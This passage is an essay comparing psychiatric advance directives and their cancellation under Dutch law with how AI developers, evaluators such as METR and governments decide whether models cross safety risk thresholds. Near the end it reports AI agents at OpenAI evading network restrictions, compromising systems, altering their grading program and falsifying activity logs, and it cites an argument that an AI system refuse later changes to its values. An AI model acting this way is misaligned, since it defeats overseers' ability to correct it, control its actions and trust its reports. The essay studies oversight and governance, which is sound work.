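P could also try to cancel the directive. Article 4:3 allows this before the directive expires, but requires the same formalities as making one, including a statement about his capacity from an independent doctor or other expert and the signatures of the care manager and the medical director. The government says in its memorandum that he can withdraw at any time if he has capacity, which suggests that the care manager and the medical director should sign once the doctor or expert has confirmed his capacity. But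 the Act does not specify what happens if they refuse or delay.

Under Article 1:5, the care manager also records when P cannot judge his interests, after consulting P's representative. The same person may therefore notice P's warning signs, plan his treatment, record his incapacity and have to sign his cancellation. Even a conscientious care manager can reason in a circle, because P may cancel only if he has capacity, but his wish to cancel looks like evidence that he has lost it. If the care manager accepts that evidence, P can never cancel when it matters.

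#### An outside assessor

An independent doctor can avoid this circular reasoning only by looking for evidence of incapacity other than the wish to cancel, such as a false belief about what would happen to P's money and home without treatment.

The 2008 rules also required a statement from a psychiatrist who was not treating the person, but waived it if the treating psychiatrist agreed to the withdrawal. The current Act has no such waiver, so P needs an independent statement even if he has been well for a year and his whole team supports him. Restoring the waiver would make sense for periods when none of his signs are present. If it also applied during an episode, a tired psychiatrist might let P cancel the directive just to avoid an argument.

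#### A presumption of capacity

The assessor also needs a rule for doubtful cases. The government says in its memorandum that international law requires that people be presumed to have capacity and that formal testing be used with restraint.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people try to cancel their directives in the first week of an episode, and 30 of them still have capacity. An assessor who presumes capacity unless there is clear evidence against it might let 29 of those 30 cancel, along with 21 of the 70 who have lost capacity. A more suspicious assessor might let 24 of the 30 and seven of the 70 cancel. The presumption would then let five more people with capacity cancel, but also 14 more without it.

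That may still be the right choice, because the five would otherwise remain bound despite a competent decision. But the 14 might lose the protection they had arranged, and some would be furious when they recovered. A waiting period before cancellation takes effect could reduce this risk, provided that anyone who has capacity stays free in the meantime.

#### Expiry and review

Under the 2008 rules, a directive lasted at most one year, so P could get out of it by doing nothing, without having to convince anyone that he was well. Under the current rules, a directive could run for twenty years. The government acknowledges that clinicians may use an outdated directive. It deliberately does not require them to update the documents when they come to use it, because this could cause delay and force them to use a crisis measure. Instead, it lets the person update their care card if possible.

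A maximum period would deal with the problem earlier, when there is no hurry. Its main drawback is that people forget to renew. If P's directive expired on the second day of an episode because nobody had booked an appointment, he would lose it just when he needed it. A reminder two months before expiry would prevent most such lapses.

Under the 2008 rules, the medical director also had to tell the inspectorate each time treatment under a directive ended, and the inspectorate then investigated whether the treatment had followed the directive. The investigation could reveal that a hospital had used the wrong drug, but not that the person regretted signing. It would be better if the directive lapsed after each use unless the person, once recovered, signed it again. Someone outside the treating team should be present at the signing, since it is hard to tell a psychiatrist whose help you may need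 again that you no longer trust the arrangement.

### A change of mind in the first week

Suppose again that P lives in the Netherlands and has a valid directive. On the fifth day of an episode, he tells his care manager that he has changed his mind. He is talking fast and has booked a trip. But he accurately describes the car and furniture he once lost, explains that his daughter now looks after his savings, and says he would rather risk another bad month than spend it in hospital. An independent psychiatrist examines him and finds that he still has capacity.

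The table shows how different rules would treat him.

| Rules | His refusal | Cancelling the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rules of 2008 | A court could order admission because of his signs, but the hospital would have to discharge him as capable | Needs an outside psychiatrist's statement, unless his own psychiatrist agrees |
| Current Dutch Act | Should prevail, unless his life is in acute danger or he puts others at considerable risk | Needs an independent statement and the signatures of the care manager and medical director |
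| Gergel and Owen's proposal | Prevails | Possible whenever he has capacity |
| Standing and Lawlor's proposal | Gives way to the directive, unless there is sufficient evidence that he has genuinely changed his mind | Possible later |

Standing and Lawlor might release him too, because the arrangement with his daughter is a new fact that makes his change of mind easier to believe. Without a new reason, they would probably hold him to the directive.

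Suppose P goes home and has clearly lost capacity a week later. If he has completed the cancellation, his clinicians can use only the ordinary law. If the medical director has not yet signed, the directive is still formally in force, but P's last competent choice was to refuse. Under precedent autonomy, that refusal should prevail over the directive for the same reason that the directive would otherwise prevail over what he says in mania. One competent refusal in the first week could therefore block the directive for the rest of the episode, including when the case for using it is strongest.

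The psychiatrist can avoid much of this difficulty by asking P on the fifth day whether he would want the directive to apply if he got worse. He might well refuse hospital now but still want it if he starts giving away his furniture. In that case, his refusal covers only his present condition, and the directive can still be used later. If he says he doesn't want treatment even then, he is trying to cancel the directive.

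If P cancels the directive while his signs are present, it could require a second conversation with the same psychiatrist three days later. He would stay out of hospital in the meantime because he has capacity. He could still cancel, but he would have to follow this procedure, much as people need witnesses to change a will. If he lost capacity before the second conversation, the directive would apply.

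This could still wrong a woman who sincerely changed her mind on Monday and lost capacity on Wednesday, because she would receive treatment against her last competent wish. But she would have accepted that risk when she signed, and treating her seems a smaller wrong than detaining every capable person who refuses in the first week. The formalities of the current Dutch Act can cause a similar wait, but its length depends on when a doctor and two signatories are available rather than on anything the person chose when well.

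## Who decides that an AI system has crossed a risk threshold

The leading AI developers have also published safety frameworks, which commit them in advance to stated measures if their models reach stated levels of capability or risk. A level that requires action is called a risk threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is reached when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

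At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company's own leadership decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Outside organisations test the models and criticise the companies' reasoning, and governments can sometimes block a release. But the companies' safety frameworks don't require anyone outside the company to agree before it declares a model below a threshold.

### Inside the companies

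Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out the procedure in most detail. Every three to six months, Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts to comment as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.

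The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. These rules make a bad decision harder to hide, but they don't let employees reverse it.

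OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

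In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it added safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own teams run tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a level, the company cannot release it generally until an internal governance body accepts the safety case.

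| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Its own specialists, with some outside testers | Its own teams, with some outside testers | Its own teams, with some outside testers |
| Recommendation | The specialists who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | The staff who prepare the safety case |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An internal governance body |
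| Power to overrule | The board, through its ordinary authority over the chief executive | The board | Google's management |
| Changes to thresholds | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |

The companies also decide what they must do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model that has reached the High threshold until the company has safeguards that, in its own judgement, sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

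Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

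Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a model capable of automating AI research, but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It says it may also pause for other reasons. But a model crossing a threshold no longer means that Anthropic must stop.

### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

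In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having found that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and filters aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests had shown that the model had more knowledge of such weapons than earlier models, and the company concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

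The decision followed from the burden of proof in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in version 2.2. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model might have crossed one. Its leadership could therefore act without first settling whether the model had done so.

Opus 4 may not yet have been dangerous enough to need the precaution. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This doesn't show that the models gave no help, and laboratory work is only one part of making a weapon. But if Opus 4 was below the threshold, the mistake did fairly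 little harm, because the filters covered a narrow range of requests.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold.

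Testing cannot always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June 2026 release. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). When a model solves a task, testers need a harder one that it might fail, since failure would be some evidence of a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

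By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research had the same problem, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

#### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training. The higher one concerns well-funded teams trying to develop a new kind of weapon, who would currently need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can do that specialist's job, from design to dissemination. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

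In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its own model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, and no outside body had to confirm this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that threshold tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, so a model wrongly judged to be below the higher one would still have some safeguards. Those safeguards would not yet cover the requests that a sophisticated weapons team would make. Even a correct judgment protects people only if the safeguards work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests.

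### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

The hardest decision of 2026 concerned whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A model meets the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Even without such a model, Anthropic can find the threshold met if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even more acceleration.

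Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers at the earlier rate might triple both their computing power and how efficiently they use it each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

On 8 July 2026, Anthropic changed the definition to specify that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company argues that AI might then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, with no sign of a runaway process. The distinction is sensible, and Anthropic published it. But the change also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, a week before the assessment date for the company's next Risk Report.

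That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and includes Claude's review of the assessment of risk from misaligned models. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

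METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's own estimate as roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic uses a slightly different baseline, which is progress before AI contributed much to research. We cannot tell from an interval that wide whether the true figure is above or below two.

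People with similar evidence therefore reached different conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and had not seen the unredacted report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

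#### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

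Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. He also thinks there is good reason to rely on expectations, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is over. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic conceded that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

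But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic also prevented METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. The company may well be right, and an early finding is more cautious than a late one, but readers have to take most of the evidence on trust.

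The finding did not determine what Anthropic would do next, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy lists several plans for this threshold, including ambitious security research, keeping complete logs of critical AI development, and using AI systems to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic also recommends stronger safety arguments at this threshold, but it treats them as a goal for the whole industry, not as a condition for continuing its own work.

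### What outside reviewers can see and do

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times in 2026 and has often accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and poorly designed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work.

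In October, METR published its review of another part of the August report, on whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call this risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

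If a model is safe mainly because of what it cannot do, there is less reason to expect each more capable model to be safe. So although METR and Anthropic agreed on the word "low", they disagreed about how much anyone could infer from it about the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

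METR's access then improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, so readers know that important evidence is missing but cannot judge it themselves.

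Other developers have also let METR examine their systems, though less fully. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how the companies used and monitored these models.

#### Review without authority

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR could not check Anthropic the way a government regulator can check a bank.

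The charge about authority is correct. METR's doubts in October did not oblige Anthropic to rewrite its report, strengthen its monitoring or withdraw a model. The charge about closeness is harder to assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an auditor with such ties might have to step aside. But METR has also published blunt criticism of Anthropic's reports, and it reported an estimate that made Anthropic's public figure look too reassuring.

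Anthropic also has considerable control over when an outside review is compulsory. Its policy requires one only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed. This rule is hard to apply after the November finding, because Anthropic has met the threshold without concluding that any particular model has. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and under a narrow reading the next report might not need an outside review.

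The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap by requesting an external review of any Risk Report, a power it has had since April 2026. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report at the time of writing.

### A government institute tests OpenAI's models

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a test that supported the rating, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had built a simulated company network with strengthened defences and no deliberately planted way in. In every run that finished, both models took control of the network without human help and did original security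 research to do it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed to take control.

The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what they can do but doesn't show what an ordinary user could get them to do. No defenders were trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so a real company might be harder to attack than the result suggests. Even with these limits, the gap between the newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol is striking.

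OpenAI still certified the rating itself. The institute provided evidence from outside the company, but OpenAI's framework would not have required the company to change the rating if the institute had disagreed. The framework also allows release of a model rated Critical once OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient, and GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public.

### What the law adds

GovAI notes that safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws mostly let developers make their own decisions but require them to explain and report those decisions.

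California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and give it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

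Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI define their own risk levels and the criteria for accepting them, then report to the European Commission's AI Office. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled, so a public authority can reject a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

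OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. Its risk process covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses only internally, because of the risk that they could get around human oversight. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

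#### Access before release in the United States

The US federal government has taken a less formal approach. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so on paper a developer could hear the government's concerns and release the model anyway.

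On 12 June, the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

In Anthropic's case, the government made the decision and the company had to comply. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the department did not need to find that either model had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds. The department could therefore act quickly, without waiting for the company to agree that there was a danger, but there was no published threshold to check its decision against. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing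 to release information about its testing framework.

Anyone worried about overcautious officials or reckless companies has reason to want more disclosure. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the department stopped a real danger for 19 days or withdrew two acceptable models by mistake.

#### Proposals to move the decision outside

Anthropic does not think developers should make these decisions alone in the long run. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. The policy suggests that, in the meantime, independent auditors or standards bodies could do some of this voluntarily.

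*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Someone would need to measure the speed to enforce a limit, and METR's wide interval for Anthropic suggests this would be difficult even with good access. A law would have to specify who makes the estimate and what happens when the limit falls inside the margin of error.

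Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is stricter than anything in the company's plan for the automated-research threshold. It is also voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when the measures have caught up.

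## How far the psychiatric case applies to AI thresholds

A company that publishes a safety framework does something like what P wants to do. It commits itself in advance to a step that it may not want to take when the time comes. Some people inside and outside Anthropic described its early policy as tying the company to the mast. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now had "no commitments, only statements of intent".

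*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies the story to AI systems instead of companies. It argues that a system should refuse some later changes to its values if whoever requests them is under a predictable bad influence.

These writers use Ulysses as an image and do not compare psychiatric directives with AI thresholds point by point. The comparison below is an argument by analogy and lacks the kind of evidence that exists on decision-making capacity in mania.

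| Part | Psychiatric directive | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | P, when well | The company, before it has built the model |
| Foreseen impairment | Mania | Commercial and competitive pressure on the company's judgement |
| Trigger condition | Warning signs, lost capacity or serious harm | A model's capability, or the risk it creates |
| Certifier | Clinicians and, in the Netherlands, a judge | Usually the company's own leadership |
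| Present refusal | P refuses to go into hospital | The company denies that the model has crossed the threshold, or changes the threshold |

### What the two cases share

P is certain in mania that he is well, and a company with a finished model has strong motives to believe that the model is safe. If it declares that the model has crossed a threshold, it may have to delay an expensive product while its rivals release theirs. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly for this reason. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

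In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Like P, they asked for help in advance, expecting that they would later be unable to stop. But they wanted a way to slow the whole industry, which is different from asking an outsider to overrule their own employer.

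Anthropic dealt with the bad incentive partly by attaching lighter consequences to its thresholds. The psychiatric equivalent would be a directive that responded to P's first signs with only a home visit. He would have less reason to hide them, but the visit might not save his furniture. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, and this finding required little of it. The declaration is consistent with lighter consequences making companies more candid, but a single case can't prove that they do.

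Both kinds of document also depend on criteria that people apply differently. A Dutch patient found it hard to tell when "a bit of excitement" became hypomania, and METR could not determine from its estimate whether AI research at Anthropic had doubled in speed. A numerical threshold doesn't help much if nobody can measure the quantity precisely. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger rather than removing it.

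Psychiatric directives and AI thresholds both involve a choice between triggering early and waiting for certainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Adding safeguards at that point is like treating P when he starts talking fast. Acting early catches more real dangers but also produces more false triggers, which are hard to recognise afterwards. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

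Finally, checking can take longer than the event allows. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents in internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The evidence was available, as it was when the Dutch patient's sister rang the clinic, but engineers who saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

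Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. They treat a growing gap between the two times as a warning, not as a threshold in itself. This seems right, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

### Where the comparison fails

In P's case, the impairment and the trigger are closely connected, because mania both threatens his possessions and distorts his judgement. For a company they are separate, because it can build a dangerous or a harmless model whether it is careful or reckless. A certifier can therefore find that a model has crossed a threshold without finding anything wrong with the company's judgement.

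Some of the certifier's work is easier with an AI model, because several teams can test copies of it at once and repeat the tests, whereas each interview with P happens only once and may affect the next. But models can also mislead their assessors. In the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A test result can be as unreliable as a doctor's impression of P when P hides his mania for half an hour.

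#### No capacity test for companies

There is no accepted test for whether a company has lost sound judgement. Psychiatrists have no gold standard for assessing capacity either, but assessors who use structured interviews largely agree. A company that releases a model after an ambiguous test result may be giving in to pressure, which its competitors also face, or it may have read the evidence correctly.

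Rosenbacke and colleagues propose records and reviews that could partly replace such a test. For every important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. If something went wrong, a review would ask whether the company had stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against its critics. These measures could reveal a bad process, but usually only after the release.

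It would be better if outside intervention did not require a finding of impaired judgement. A judge steps aside from her brother's trial because she has a conflict of interest, and nobody has to prove that she would favour him. The same reasoning supports letting someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed when the company would lose money by declaring it crossed.

#### Harm to other people

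Such a rule would resemble a capacity-insensitive directive, since it would override a company whose leaders could still think clearly. Overriding P in this way would be hard paternalism, but overriding a company would not be paternalism, because the people a dangerous model might harm are mostly outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Even the Dutch Act, which protects a capable person's refusal, makes an exception for considerable risks to others.

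Most of the debate about precedent autonomy therefore doesn't carry over. Nobody needs to show that a company's promise in 2025 outranks its wishes in 2027 before stopping it from endangering the public. The company's earlier consent is still useful, because it can give evaluators access before a legislature acts and makes it harder for the company to call its own threshold unreasonable.

The harm from a false trigger also differs. P could be confined for weeks and medicated by force, while a company would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. This supports acting on weaker evidence against a company than against a patient. But a wrongly restricted model may have users who need it, such as a hospital or a team defending a network, so the certifier can't assume that delay is harmless.

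#### Rewriting the commitment

P can't cancel a Dutch directive without an independent statement about his capacity, but a company can usually rewrite its framework by following its own procedure. Anthropic did this when it narrowed its research threshold a week before an assessment date. Many of the promises in these frameworks were weak to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which appeared before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, scored twelve companies on whether they would halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

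GovAI reports that a footnote in Anthropic's old commitment originally let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. A later version of this exception applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. P's directive has no such exception and doesn't need one, because treatment helps him whatever other patients do. A company's pause may achieve much less if its competitors continue.

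GovAI concludes that it is better for a company to admit such limits than to maintain a promise it would not keep. The same is true of directives, as the Dutch user found when his doctors ignored his request for biperiden. But a company could admit its limits and still make its remaining commitments harder to change. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once, while looser ones would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. An outside reviewer could allow exceptions for real mistakes. The company could then learn from experience without moving a threshold because a particular model was about to cross it.

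### Which certifier is best placed

The developer knows more about its models than outsiders do and can act faster. Its staff can test a model throughout training, have expectations about the next one, and can restrict access within hours. Some of the tests might help someone build a weapon, which is a good reason to limit who sees them. But the developer has a direct interest in the result, and the people a mistake would harm did not choose its leaders and cannot remove them.

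*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the best case for outside evaluators. Private auditors with secure access to confidential information could verify a company's claims, so nobody would have to rely on companies "grading their own homework", and the public would not depend entirely on governments for expertise and quick decisions. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them, as METR did in early 2026. But an evaluator needs time to understand each system and has no public mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable.

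Only a government can bind every developer in its territory, which addresses the concern that careful companies will lose to careless ones. It can demand evidence and enforce its decision, and courts and voters can hold it to account. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models show that a public body can also have the necessary technical ability.

But a government's legitimacy depends on people being able to see what it is doing. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing advanced models. Governments are under competitive pressure too. Newsday reports that less than two weeks before Trump signed the June order on government testing, he postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

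These strengths suggest that the developer should report the evidence and act first, an outside evaluator should establish what the model can do, and a public body should decide disputed cases. The Dutch procedure divides responsibility in a similar way, and its weakness would apply here too. If the evaluator reads only the developer's file, and the public body reads only the evaluator's report, all three can repeat the same mistake.

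### Proposals for independent auditors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to bring in outside auditors under an accord with the White House, published on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. By the end of January, the companies must have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

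Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work. They could do this well without ever deciding whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from such standards, but the gap she describes is real. The Dutch Act is stricter because it excludes a psychiatrist who has treated the patient within the past year.

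Other proposals would give auditing a more permanent basis:

- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whose model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.
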